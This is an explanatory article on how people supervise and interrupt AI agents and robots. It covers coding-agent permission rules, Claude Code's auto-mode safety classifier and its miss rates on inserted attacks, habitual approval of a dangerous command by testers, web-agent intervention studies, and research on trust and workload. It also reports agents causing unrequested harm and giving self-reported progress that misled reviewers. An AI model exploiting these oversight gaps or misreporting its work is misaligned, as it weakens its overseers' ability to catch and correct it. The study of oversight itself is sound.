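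A car that can reject advice can still act on a bad answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be assessed together.

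Outsiders can't easily judge how much the cars depend on this help. Markey's office reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often workers intervene. Waymo argues that little can be learned about its cars from the number of requests, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. Markey had also asked how often a worker's input changed a car's driving plan, a figure that would not be open to this objection, but Waymo withheld it as confidential.

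## How people supervise and interrupt software agents

People can supervise software agents in ways they can't supervise a robot arm. They can read an agent's plan before it starts, refuse a single command, edit a file while the agent works on it, or restore yesterday's version of that file. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to add a 10% discount for returning customers. The agent reads the shop's code, changes several files, runs tests and publishes the result. The owner can step in at any of these points.

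### What each intervention changes, and for how long

Correcting a learning robot can change its policy, but telling a coding agent about a mistake normally doesn't change the underlying language model. The correction works only while it stays in the text the model reads. To make it last, the owner has to save it somewhere the agent will look again, such as an instruction file or a list of permissions. The agent's developer may later train a new model on such exchanges, but the owner can't rely on that.

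| Way of intervening | In the shop example | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | She writes in a project file that the agent must never touch the tax settings | Every later task, if the agent reads and follows the file |
| Agreeing a plan | She tells the agent to apply the discount before tax | This task only, unless she saves the plan |
| Approving each action | She allows or refuses a command that changes the customer database | One action, unless she also clicks "don't ask again" |
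| Redirecting in mid-task | She types "leave the delivery charges alone" while the agent works | Usually the rest of the session |
| Direct editing | She corrects the discount formula herself | The edit stays in the file, but the agent may repeat the mistake elsewhere |
| Rewinding to a checkpoint | She restores the files as they were an hour ago | The later changes are gone, but any emails the agent sent stay sent |
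| Stopping | She ends the run | Half-finished work stays, and the agent learns nothing |

Permissions are the easiest lasting change to make by accident. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which sounds narrow but permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Someone who writes such a rule to get through one busy afternoon also loosens supervision of later work, much like the truck drivers who forget to switch their brake assistant back on.

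Rewinding could be more precise for software than for a robot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web agent on several tasks at once. Four wanted to return to the step that went wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. This would keep the work done before the mistake, whereas the minigolf robot's fallback discarded everything it had learned since the save.

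### Supervision before and after the run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They found that these developers did most of their supervising before the agent started and after it finished. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews were in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents than today's.

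Before the agent started work, some people maintained instruction files and lists of things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many also drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task during planning, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code by hand and left the rest to the agent.

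The hard part was knowing how much to specify to the agent. One developer imagined asking an agent for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write a program that always stops at T, whereas a programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Spelling out every such detail can take longer than writing the code.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning as it appeared. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that splitting the work into small pieces made close watching seem unnecessary. When the developers spotted a problem, redirecting the agent didn't always work. One said new instructions didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

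The developers also found the finished code hard to review. Code they hadn't written was harder to understand, and they had to reread everything after each fix in case the agent had changed other parts. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the shop example, the owner might approve a plan to apply the discount before tax and never check whether the code does so.

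### What Claude Code's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, rather than interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

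Interruptions also rose with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The approval figures count sessions and the interruption figures count turns, so they can't be added or subtracted.

More automatic approval can lead to more interruptions. A person who approves every command can block a bad one by refusing it, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run commands without her approval, interrupting is her main way to step in.

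Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If 20% of turns run without approval, the overall interruption rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. In this invented example, the rate rises only because more turns run without approval, not because anyone becomes more watchful. Comparing interruption rates separately for turns with and without approval would test this explanation.

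Anthropic takes the rise as a sign of active monitoring, but also offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

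People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages depend on how it interpreted each exchange.

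These records can't show how many mistakes people missed because, as with robots, someone who doesn't step in may be satisfied or may not be watching. Fewer interventions can also accompany better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Stopping to ask is agent gating, and as with robots, it fails when the agent is confident but wrong.

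Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to supervise complex tasks less closely than simple ones, partly because approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds.

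### Approving by habit

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful reviewers would approve that many if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users click without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

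An experiment gives stronger evidence of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

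The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. At Gusto, a payroll company that is a customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

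On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

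Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change because it sells the agent, and it promotes auto mode partly because the agent can then work for hours without waiting for anyone. It also ran or commissioned all the tests it cites. In one test, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

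In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where malicious commands are rarer and less carefully designed. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also paid little attention while their agents worked, which supports one part of Anthropic's case with evidence from outside the company. The interviews provide no evidence on how well a classifier performs in the developers' place.

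### Four ways of sharing a web task

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they used an agent in their web browsers. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. On average, people took 1.6 steps per set task and 0.9 per task of their own, while the agent took 7.1 and 6.1. (The paper's overall total of 1,476 human actions would mean 3.7 per task, which doesn't fit these averages.)

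The researchers described each person's habits with four measures. Suppose that in a ten-step task, the agent takes steps 1 to 4, the person takes 5 and 6, the agent takes 7 to 9, and the person takes 10.

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by all steps. Here it is 2 / 10 = 0.2.
- Intensity is the person's steps divided by the agent's, or 3 / 7 = 0.43.
- Position is how far through the task the person's steps come on average, or (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.7.
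- Handback is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. It is 1 / 2 = 0.5, because the person kept control at the end.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly, and usually returned control. Guo and colleagues call these groups stable, but they set the number of groups in advance, and each group has an average of only five people. The groups are useful labels, though a larger sample might divide differently.

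People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated itself, or struggled with parts of a page such as drop-down menus. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent picks the wrong one. Some people took over before anything had gone wrong, because an earlier attempt at the same task had failed.

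### Whether predicting interventions helps

If an agent could predict when its user was about to intervene, it could pause then and otherwise avoid interrupting her. Guo and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction before each of the agent's actions. The test data contained 251 steps, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The best of the trained models predicted 16 interventions, eight of them correctly, and missed the other 29. It was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting that nobody would intervene.

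The researchers report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which were right on 18% and 24% of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, did not receive this training. Given two examples and told to reason first, it caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised 74 false alarms. By these counts, it would be the better choice if missing an intervention were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

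The researchers then built the trained predictors into the web agent so that it asked for input only when they predicted the person would step in. Sixteen people, four from the original group of 20 and 12 new, rated this version 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier one. On a 7-point scale, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

This is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues credit the whole improvement to the predictions even though they did not randomly assign people to the two versions. People may have liked the new version only because it needed less watching. Comparing it with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would show whether the timing mattered.

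### When people watch, join in or stop the agent

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied designers who shared a drawing canvas with an agent. The first agent couldn't distinguish its own changes from the designers', so it sometimes reversed their edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked. The researchers then built Cleo, which tracks the person's changes separately and revises its plan when those changes conflict with the plan.

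Twelve professional designers made 255 requests to Cleo, and the researchers interviewed them the next day using recordings of their work. The table shows what the designers did while Cleo carried out each request. They often did several things during one request, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the designer did | Share of requests | When this tended to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Left Cleo alone | 69% | She knew what it could do, and her own work mattered more |
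| Watched | 70% | She didn't yet know what it could do, or had no more pressing work |
| Gave new instructions | 27% | She had some work of her own and found it easier to explain in words |
| Worked alongside it | 34% | She had no other work and found it easier to show what she wanted |
| Stopped it | 7% | She didn't know how to intervene, or thought it couldn't do the task |

Designers worked alongside the agent Cleo in several ways. Some edited the element it was working on to show it a change. Others completed a part it hadn't reached yet, or copied a half-finished design and developed the copy themselves. An agent should apply the first kind of edit to similar elements, remove a part the designer has completed from its list of tasks, and leave the designer's copy alone.

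Errors prompted only some of these interventions, so a more reliable agent would reduce them without ending them. Designers stepped in because Cleo had misread the task (10.6% of requests) or because its work had become poor (15.3%). They also did so to get usable results sooner (14.5%), refine details (9.8%), assign a new task (15.3%) or pursue an idea that Cleo's unfinished work had given them (4.3%).

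Designers who didn't yet know Cleo's abilities often watched it work from beginning to end without stepping in, even when they saw a problem, because they wanted to find out how well it would do. Newcomers to Claude Code interrupt less, perhaps partly because they too are watching closely to learn what the agent can do.

Designers stopped Cleo in only about 18 of the 255 requests, so there is little evidence about why they stopped it. Still, someone who stops an agent because she can't see how to correct it loses work that a small change might have saved. A pause button that let her edit the unfinished work would give her another option. It would also make usage records easier to interpret, since a stop can now mean that the task was hopeless, that redirecting had failed, or that the person never found the right control.

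### What people notice in a record of actions

An agent that works unattended usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of tickets for four visits, a task with an easily missed trap. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

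The trace was long, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show, for example, that the agent looked up ticket prices without showing that it looked up the wrong ones.

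The third study tested an interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the full trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary trace.

Judging by the published averages, people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. People found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements added to this false confidence, because the ticks were based on the agent's own account of what it had done.

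The study was small, and the researchers wrote the lists by hand, so automatically generated lists could work better or worse. Still, the study suggests that a clearer record of what an agent did saves people time but may not help them catch more mistakes. For the shop owner, a line saying "assumed that the discount also applies to delivery" would be more useful than a tick beside "discount added", because she can quickly see whether she disagrees with the assumption.

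### Fewer checks, in better places

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents gradually make people worse at supervising them. They apply what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the current situation, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. A developer who hasn't written the shop's code for a year will struggle to see why the discount is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train later agents on the responses of people who were no longer paying attention.

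Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues agree that routine approval often fails. Once approval prompts are removed, Anthropic expects experienced users to monitor the agent and step in, while Mitchell and colleagues expect attention and skill to fade unless developers and employers actively maintain them.

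The tester experiment supports removing routine prompts, since people caught so few of the dangerous commands. But it can't show whether people use the time they save to watch the agent, and the interviews with developers suggest that many do something else. According to Anthropic's later research on Claude Code, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and it is hard to watch anything closely for that long.

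A classifier also can't replace every kind of check. It can block a command that would delete the customer database, but applying the discount after tax breaks no safety rule and may be what another shop wants. The web users and designers often stepped in over preferences like these. It's better to settle them when agreeing on a plan, and the owner can then check a list of assumptions at the end for any that were missed.

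Showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them read the prompts. Even early in a session, when the testers had seen few prompts, they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. If auto mode detects 89% of such commands but asks the user whether to go ahead, and she refuses as rarely as the testers did, the check would stop only about 15% of them (0.89 × 0.17). The check works much better if overriding a block requires something more deliberate than clicking "yes".

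Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve commands that would send a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This resembles the "strategic points of friction" that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The friction is tolerable because such commands are rare. If she had to do the same for every file the agent edited, she would probably turn auto mode off permanently.

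## How intervening affects trust and effort

A developer may let a coding agent run without approving each command because she trusts it or because she is tired of clicking. Experienced Claude Code users do this more often than newcomers, but usage records can't show which reason applies. Trust and effort affect when people step in, and stepping in changes both.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

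*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as letting a robotic arm carry a cup. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

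Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much leave it alone when they should step in. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust is too low, people give up useful help, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

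Trust can also match a robot's average reliability without matching its reliability on each task. Suppose the arm safely shelves 95% of mugs and 65% of wine glasses, and its owner expects 80% for both. She will watch the mugs too closely and the glasses not closely enough. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They use "resolution" for how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Resolution matters a lot with a learning agent, because an owner whose trust hardly changes will still be watching the arm closely long after it has mastered the job.

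### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual skill, and worked by hand when the reverse was true. Some also leaned towards one kind of control out of habit, whichever they trusted more.

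A simple formula with invented numbers shows how this works. Let T be the owner's trust in the arm and C her confidence in her own steering, both out of 10, and let the probability that she leaves the arm in control be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − C))).

When an operator's trust in the arm (T) is 7 and her confidence in her own steering (C) is 5, the probability that she leaves the arm in control (P) is 0.88. If the arm then drops a cup and T falls to 4, P falls to 0.27, so she will probably steer the next cup herself. If she then drops two cups in a row and C falls to 3, P rises to 0.73. She will probably let the arm take over again, although it hasn't improved and her trust in it is still 4. Someone who looked only at how often she took over would wrongly conclude that her trust had recovered.

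MILE, the model of interventions by Korkmaz and Bıyık, has much the same structure but also subtracts the trouble of intervening.

Some results don't fit this comparison. In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people corrected the more competent robot earlier, and more often unnecessarily, although they presumably had more reason to trust it. Trust may affect short corrections differently from switches to manual control, because a person making a short correction isn't rejecting the robot for the rest of the job.

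Trust and self-confidence may also be hard to separate. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. A regression analysis linked people's trust in the robot more strongly to their own actions than to its performance. An owner who takes over clumsily might therefore lose trust in the arm as well as confidence in herself.

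### A little control makes an imperfect system acceptable

People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when their own mistakes are bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people adjust the algorithm's answers would change this. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for better predictions. They could use a statistical model instead of their own judgement, and the researchers told them that its answers were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

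In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

The second study, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. With a limit of 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, so cutting the limit from 10 to 2 made no detectable difference. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than the limit allowed, averaging 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

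The groups that could adjust the model's forecasts predicted more accurately because more of their members used the model. More freedom to adjust didn't improve accuracy. In the second round of a third study, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted its forecasts freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. Participants chose among these methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers assigned the options each participant could choose from, and people offered limited adjustment also did better than people offered free adjustment.

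The first two studies are stronger evidence about reliance than about trust. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in confidence or in estimates of the model's accuracy, even though the groups had made very different choices. People may have accepted the model because they could step in if it produced an absurd result, without trusting it more.

The third study, with 818 people, does suggest a change in attitude. After a first round of forecasts, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than people who had been unable to change anything. For the second round, 30% of the first group chose to use the model's forecasts without adjustments, compared with 12% of the second group. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't learned how bad they were at it, which may explain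 part of the gap. After the second round, the first group also rated the model more highly relative to themselves.

### Correcting errors can lower trust

An experiment on photographs had the opposite result. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people viewed 90 images in three rounds. A supposed AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces and made mistakes in 18 of the images. All participants judged whether the boxes in each image were correct. One group also had to fix the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones.

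The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added 45-second pauses to make this believable, but the researchers had prepared every box beforehand. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

People who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether or not it improved. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy. The people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed the system was learning and had to sit through pauses.

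Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these differences by comparing four groups, 107 people in all, with accuracy held at 80%. Two groups fixed boxes and two only judged them. In each pair, one group believed that the system was learning and the other didn't. This belief had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured.

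According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback on a task with an objective answer lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment, neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for accuracy came close. The only significant effect of fixing boxes was that people took a more negative view of how the system had changed. The 2020 experiment had found no such effect. Two of the four groups consisted of participants from that experiment, so this isn't an independent replication. The evidence that correcting lowers trust still comes mainly from the 2020 results.

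In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, the system labeled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each answer. One group only reviewed the answers, a second corrected them and rated the words, and a third also picked better words. Participants' trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

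Every group in the text experiments thought the system was getting better, while every group in the photograph experiment thought it was getting worse. Its accuracy was 80% throughout. People's trust can evidently drift too high or too low even when the system doesn't change, so a rising or falling trust score is weak evidence about an agent's progress.

### Why the results differ

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting an error makes it more memorable. A right answer takes one click, but a person has to find, delete and redraw a wrong one. With 72 right images and 18 wrong ones, the true accuracy is 80%. If each error counts double in a person's memory, she would estimate the accuracy at 72 / (72 + 36), or 67%. This explanation fits the results for the photographs, but the people who picked better words for the text system also spent extra effort on its faults, and they didn't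 rate it lower.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute that to subjectivity. People can disagree about which five words matter most, but not about whether a face is in the box, so choosing words may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the list of words explains the system's answer. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity by itself.

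A lack of visible progress can't easily explain the 2020 results. People who saw the accuracy rise were more convinced that the system was using their feedback than people who saw it stay level, but they didn't trust it significantly more. However, the improvement was unrelated to their corrections. Someone who drew a box around a face in profile couldn't check whether the system then began to find faces in profile. The owner of a robot arm can see whether a tilt they corrected comes back, so the experiment may understate how much visible progress matters.

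The contrast with Dietvorst and colleagues is probably best explained by what people gained from intervening. Their participants could change the forecasts that determined their own pay, or leave a forecast alone if they liked it. The participants who fixed boxes had no use for the photographs and had to correct every mistake, so the system's errors meant more work for them, while the promised benefit was to the system.

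The two sets of experiments also measured different outcomes, mainly whether people chose to use a system in one set and how they rated it in the other. A person may prefer a system she can correct, yet think less of it after an hour of correcting it. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give everyone the same corrections to make and vary whether a correction fixes the current result, trains the system for later, or does both, as a recorded takeover does.

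### How the timing of failures matters

Most researchers ask participants about trust once, at the end of a session. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out that this hides changes during the session and may give too much weight to the first or last thing that happened.

Suppose two owners rate their trust in a robot every ten minutes for an hour. The first sees it fail early and gives ratings of 8, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The second sees it fail at the end and gives ratings of 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3. A final questionnaire would show higher trust for the first owner, 7 against 3, but the second owner has the higher average over the hour, 7.2 against 5.5. The average is a better guide to how closely each owner watched the robot.

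In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, who worked on the 2013 study, says that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or at the end. This complicates teaching a robot from scratch, since a learning robot makes most of its mistakes at the start, before its supervisor has seen it do anything well. In the 2012 study, drops in reliability also changed how often and when people switched the robot between levels of autonomy.

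The 2013 experiment also tested the effects of showing people how confident the robot was. Yanco reports that this did not change their trust but led them to divide control between themselves and the robot more sensibly. It also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often. A report from the same research project, republished by Grantome, says that such information can improve trust, but also says that it increases workload.

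Yanco recommends showing the information only when the robot is failing. This would spare people needless interruptions, but a robot that doesn't detect its own failure won't show anything. According to the project report, operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its surroundings. An owner who has stopped watching may report high trust because she no longer sees the robot's mistakes.

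### Trust after a correction

Trust can recover without an apology or explanation from the robot. Violette and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, found that successful attempts restored people's view of a robot's reliability after a failure. A success right after a failure improved that view as much as any other success did.

The type of failure also affected how unreliable a robot seemed, with people judging it less harshly when it smoothly carried out the wrong plan than when it bungled or left out an action. Yet in the salad study by Huang and colleagues, people rated the robot smoothly pouring dishwasher pods as the most serious error. Both results can hold because a robot can look competent while making a terrible mistake. Someone who judges it by how smoothly it moves may therefore trust it too much when it has misunderstood the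 task.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes*, measured trust just before and after a correction. In their study, 252 people recruited online watched 10-second videos of a simulated robot in a kitchen and a factory. The robot made one of four errors, such as reaching for the wrong place or holding its gripper at the wrong angle. Participants typed a warning, rated their trust from 1 to 5, watched the robot correct itself and then rated their trust again.

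For all four errors, average trust rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 before the correction to about 4.2 afterwards. The typical answer went from "distrust" or "completely distrust" to "trust". The researchers say the correction restored 73% of the initial level, but they compared the ratings with a preset level instead of asking people how much they trusted the robot before the mistake.

The size of the jump is weak evidence of how trust would recover in a real kitchen. The tutorial seems to have suggested which low ratings to give a failing robot, which would have made trust look lower at the start than it was. The study didn't include a robot that corrected itself without a warning, so the recovery may have come from the success alone. Every corrected video also ended well, but the system that interpreted the warnings avoided failure in only about 67% of cases. If a robot arm ignored or misread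 one correction in three, its owner might trust it less each time.

Researchers have studied repeated failures less than single ones, as Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) note in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Their study examines how the order of failures and the robot's awareness of them affect people's views. Repetition matters especially with a learning agent, because an error that recurs after a correction also shows that the correction didn't work.

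None of these experiments tracked people's trust in an agent that was actually learning from them. The box-drawing system had fixed answers, the forecasting model never changed, and the shape-sorting robot followed fixed plans, though people thought they were teaching it. When a system does learn, trust may rise simply because the system has improved, so fixed behaviour gives researchers more control. Honeycutt and colleagues criticise earlier studies with real updates for not separating the effect of teaching from the effect of improvement, and the higher satisfaction in the minigolf study has the same problem. A fair comparison would show a second group the same improving agent without letting them teach it.

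### Measuring the effort of supervision

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. It asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, each from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean a heavier load, except on the performance question, where they mean the person thinks they did worse.

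Suppose the owner rates an hour with the arm at 70 for mental demand, 20 for physical demand, 50 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance. The plain average is 45. In the full version, she also looks at all 15 possible pairs of items and says which of the two contributed more to her workload. Each item's weight is the number of times she picks it. If mental demand wins five times, effort four, time pressure three, frustration two, performance once and physical demand never, her score is

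(5 × 70 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 20) / 15 = 57.

The same hour scores 45 or 57 depending on the version of the questionnaire, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they used the same version. A total score may also not show what made the work hard. Moving a robot's arm by hand, which strains the body, could get the same score as using a joystick, which strains the mind. And because people usually answer once, at the end, the questionnaire doesn't show whether the last ten minutes were harder than the first.

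### How tiredness changes the feedback

Giving people more control can backfire if using it takes more thought than they want to give. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which extra control raised people's mental load, which can lead them to use the controls less even when the controls work. The operators who saw the robot's confidence made better decisions about who should steer, but they had to work harder, and it isn't clear that they would have kept this up all day.

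Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. Tiredness may have caused some of this drop, but the testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts. Either would make late approvals less informative than early ones.

The models of intervention described earlier suggest that an owner's tiredness could mislead a learning agent. Tiredness would raise the intervention cost in MILE's formula, so the owner would let more mistakes pass. If the agent counts silence as approval, it would then learn that those mistakes are fine.

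Tiredness could also make her choices more erratic, lowering β, her rationality coefficient. In the two-goal example, one correction from an owner with a β of 1 raises the probability that she wants the cup upright from 0.50 to 0.77. If her β has dropped to 0.5, the same correction should raise it only to 0.66. An agent that measured her β in the morning and never updated it would treat her slips in the evening as stronger evidence of what she wants than they are.

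These predictions come from formulas, and the experiments on correcting images and text, which lasted 11 to 24 minutes on average, were too short to test them. Pay may have affected effort in the text task, which the online workers finished in 19 minutes on average and the students in 24. Honeycutt and colleagues think the workers hurried because they earned a flat fee, so finishing sooner raised their hourly pay. Supervisors paid per completed task would have the same reason to hurry.

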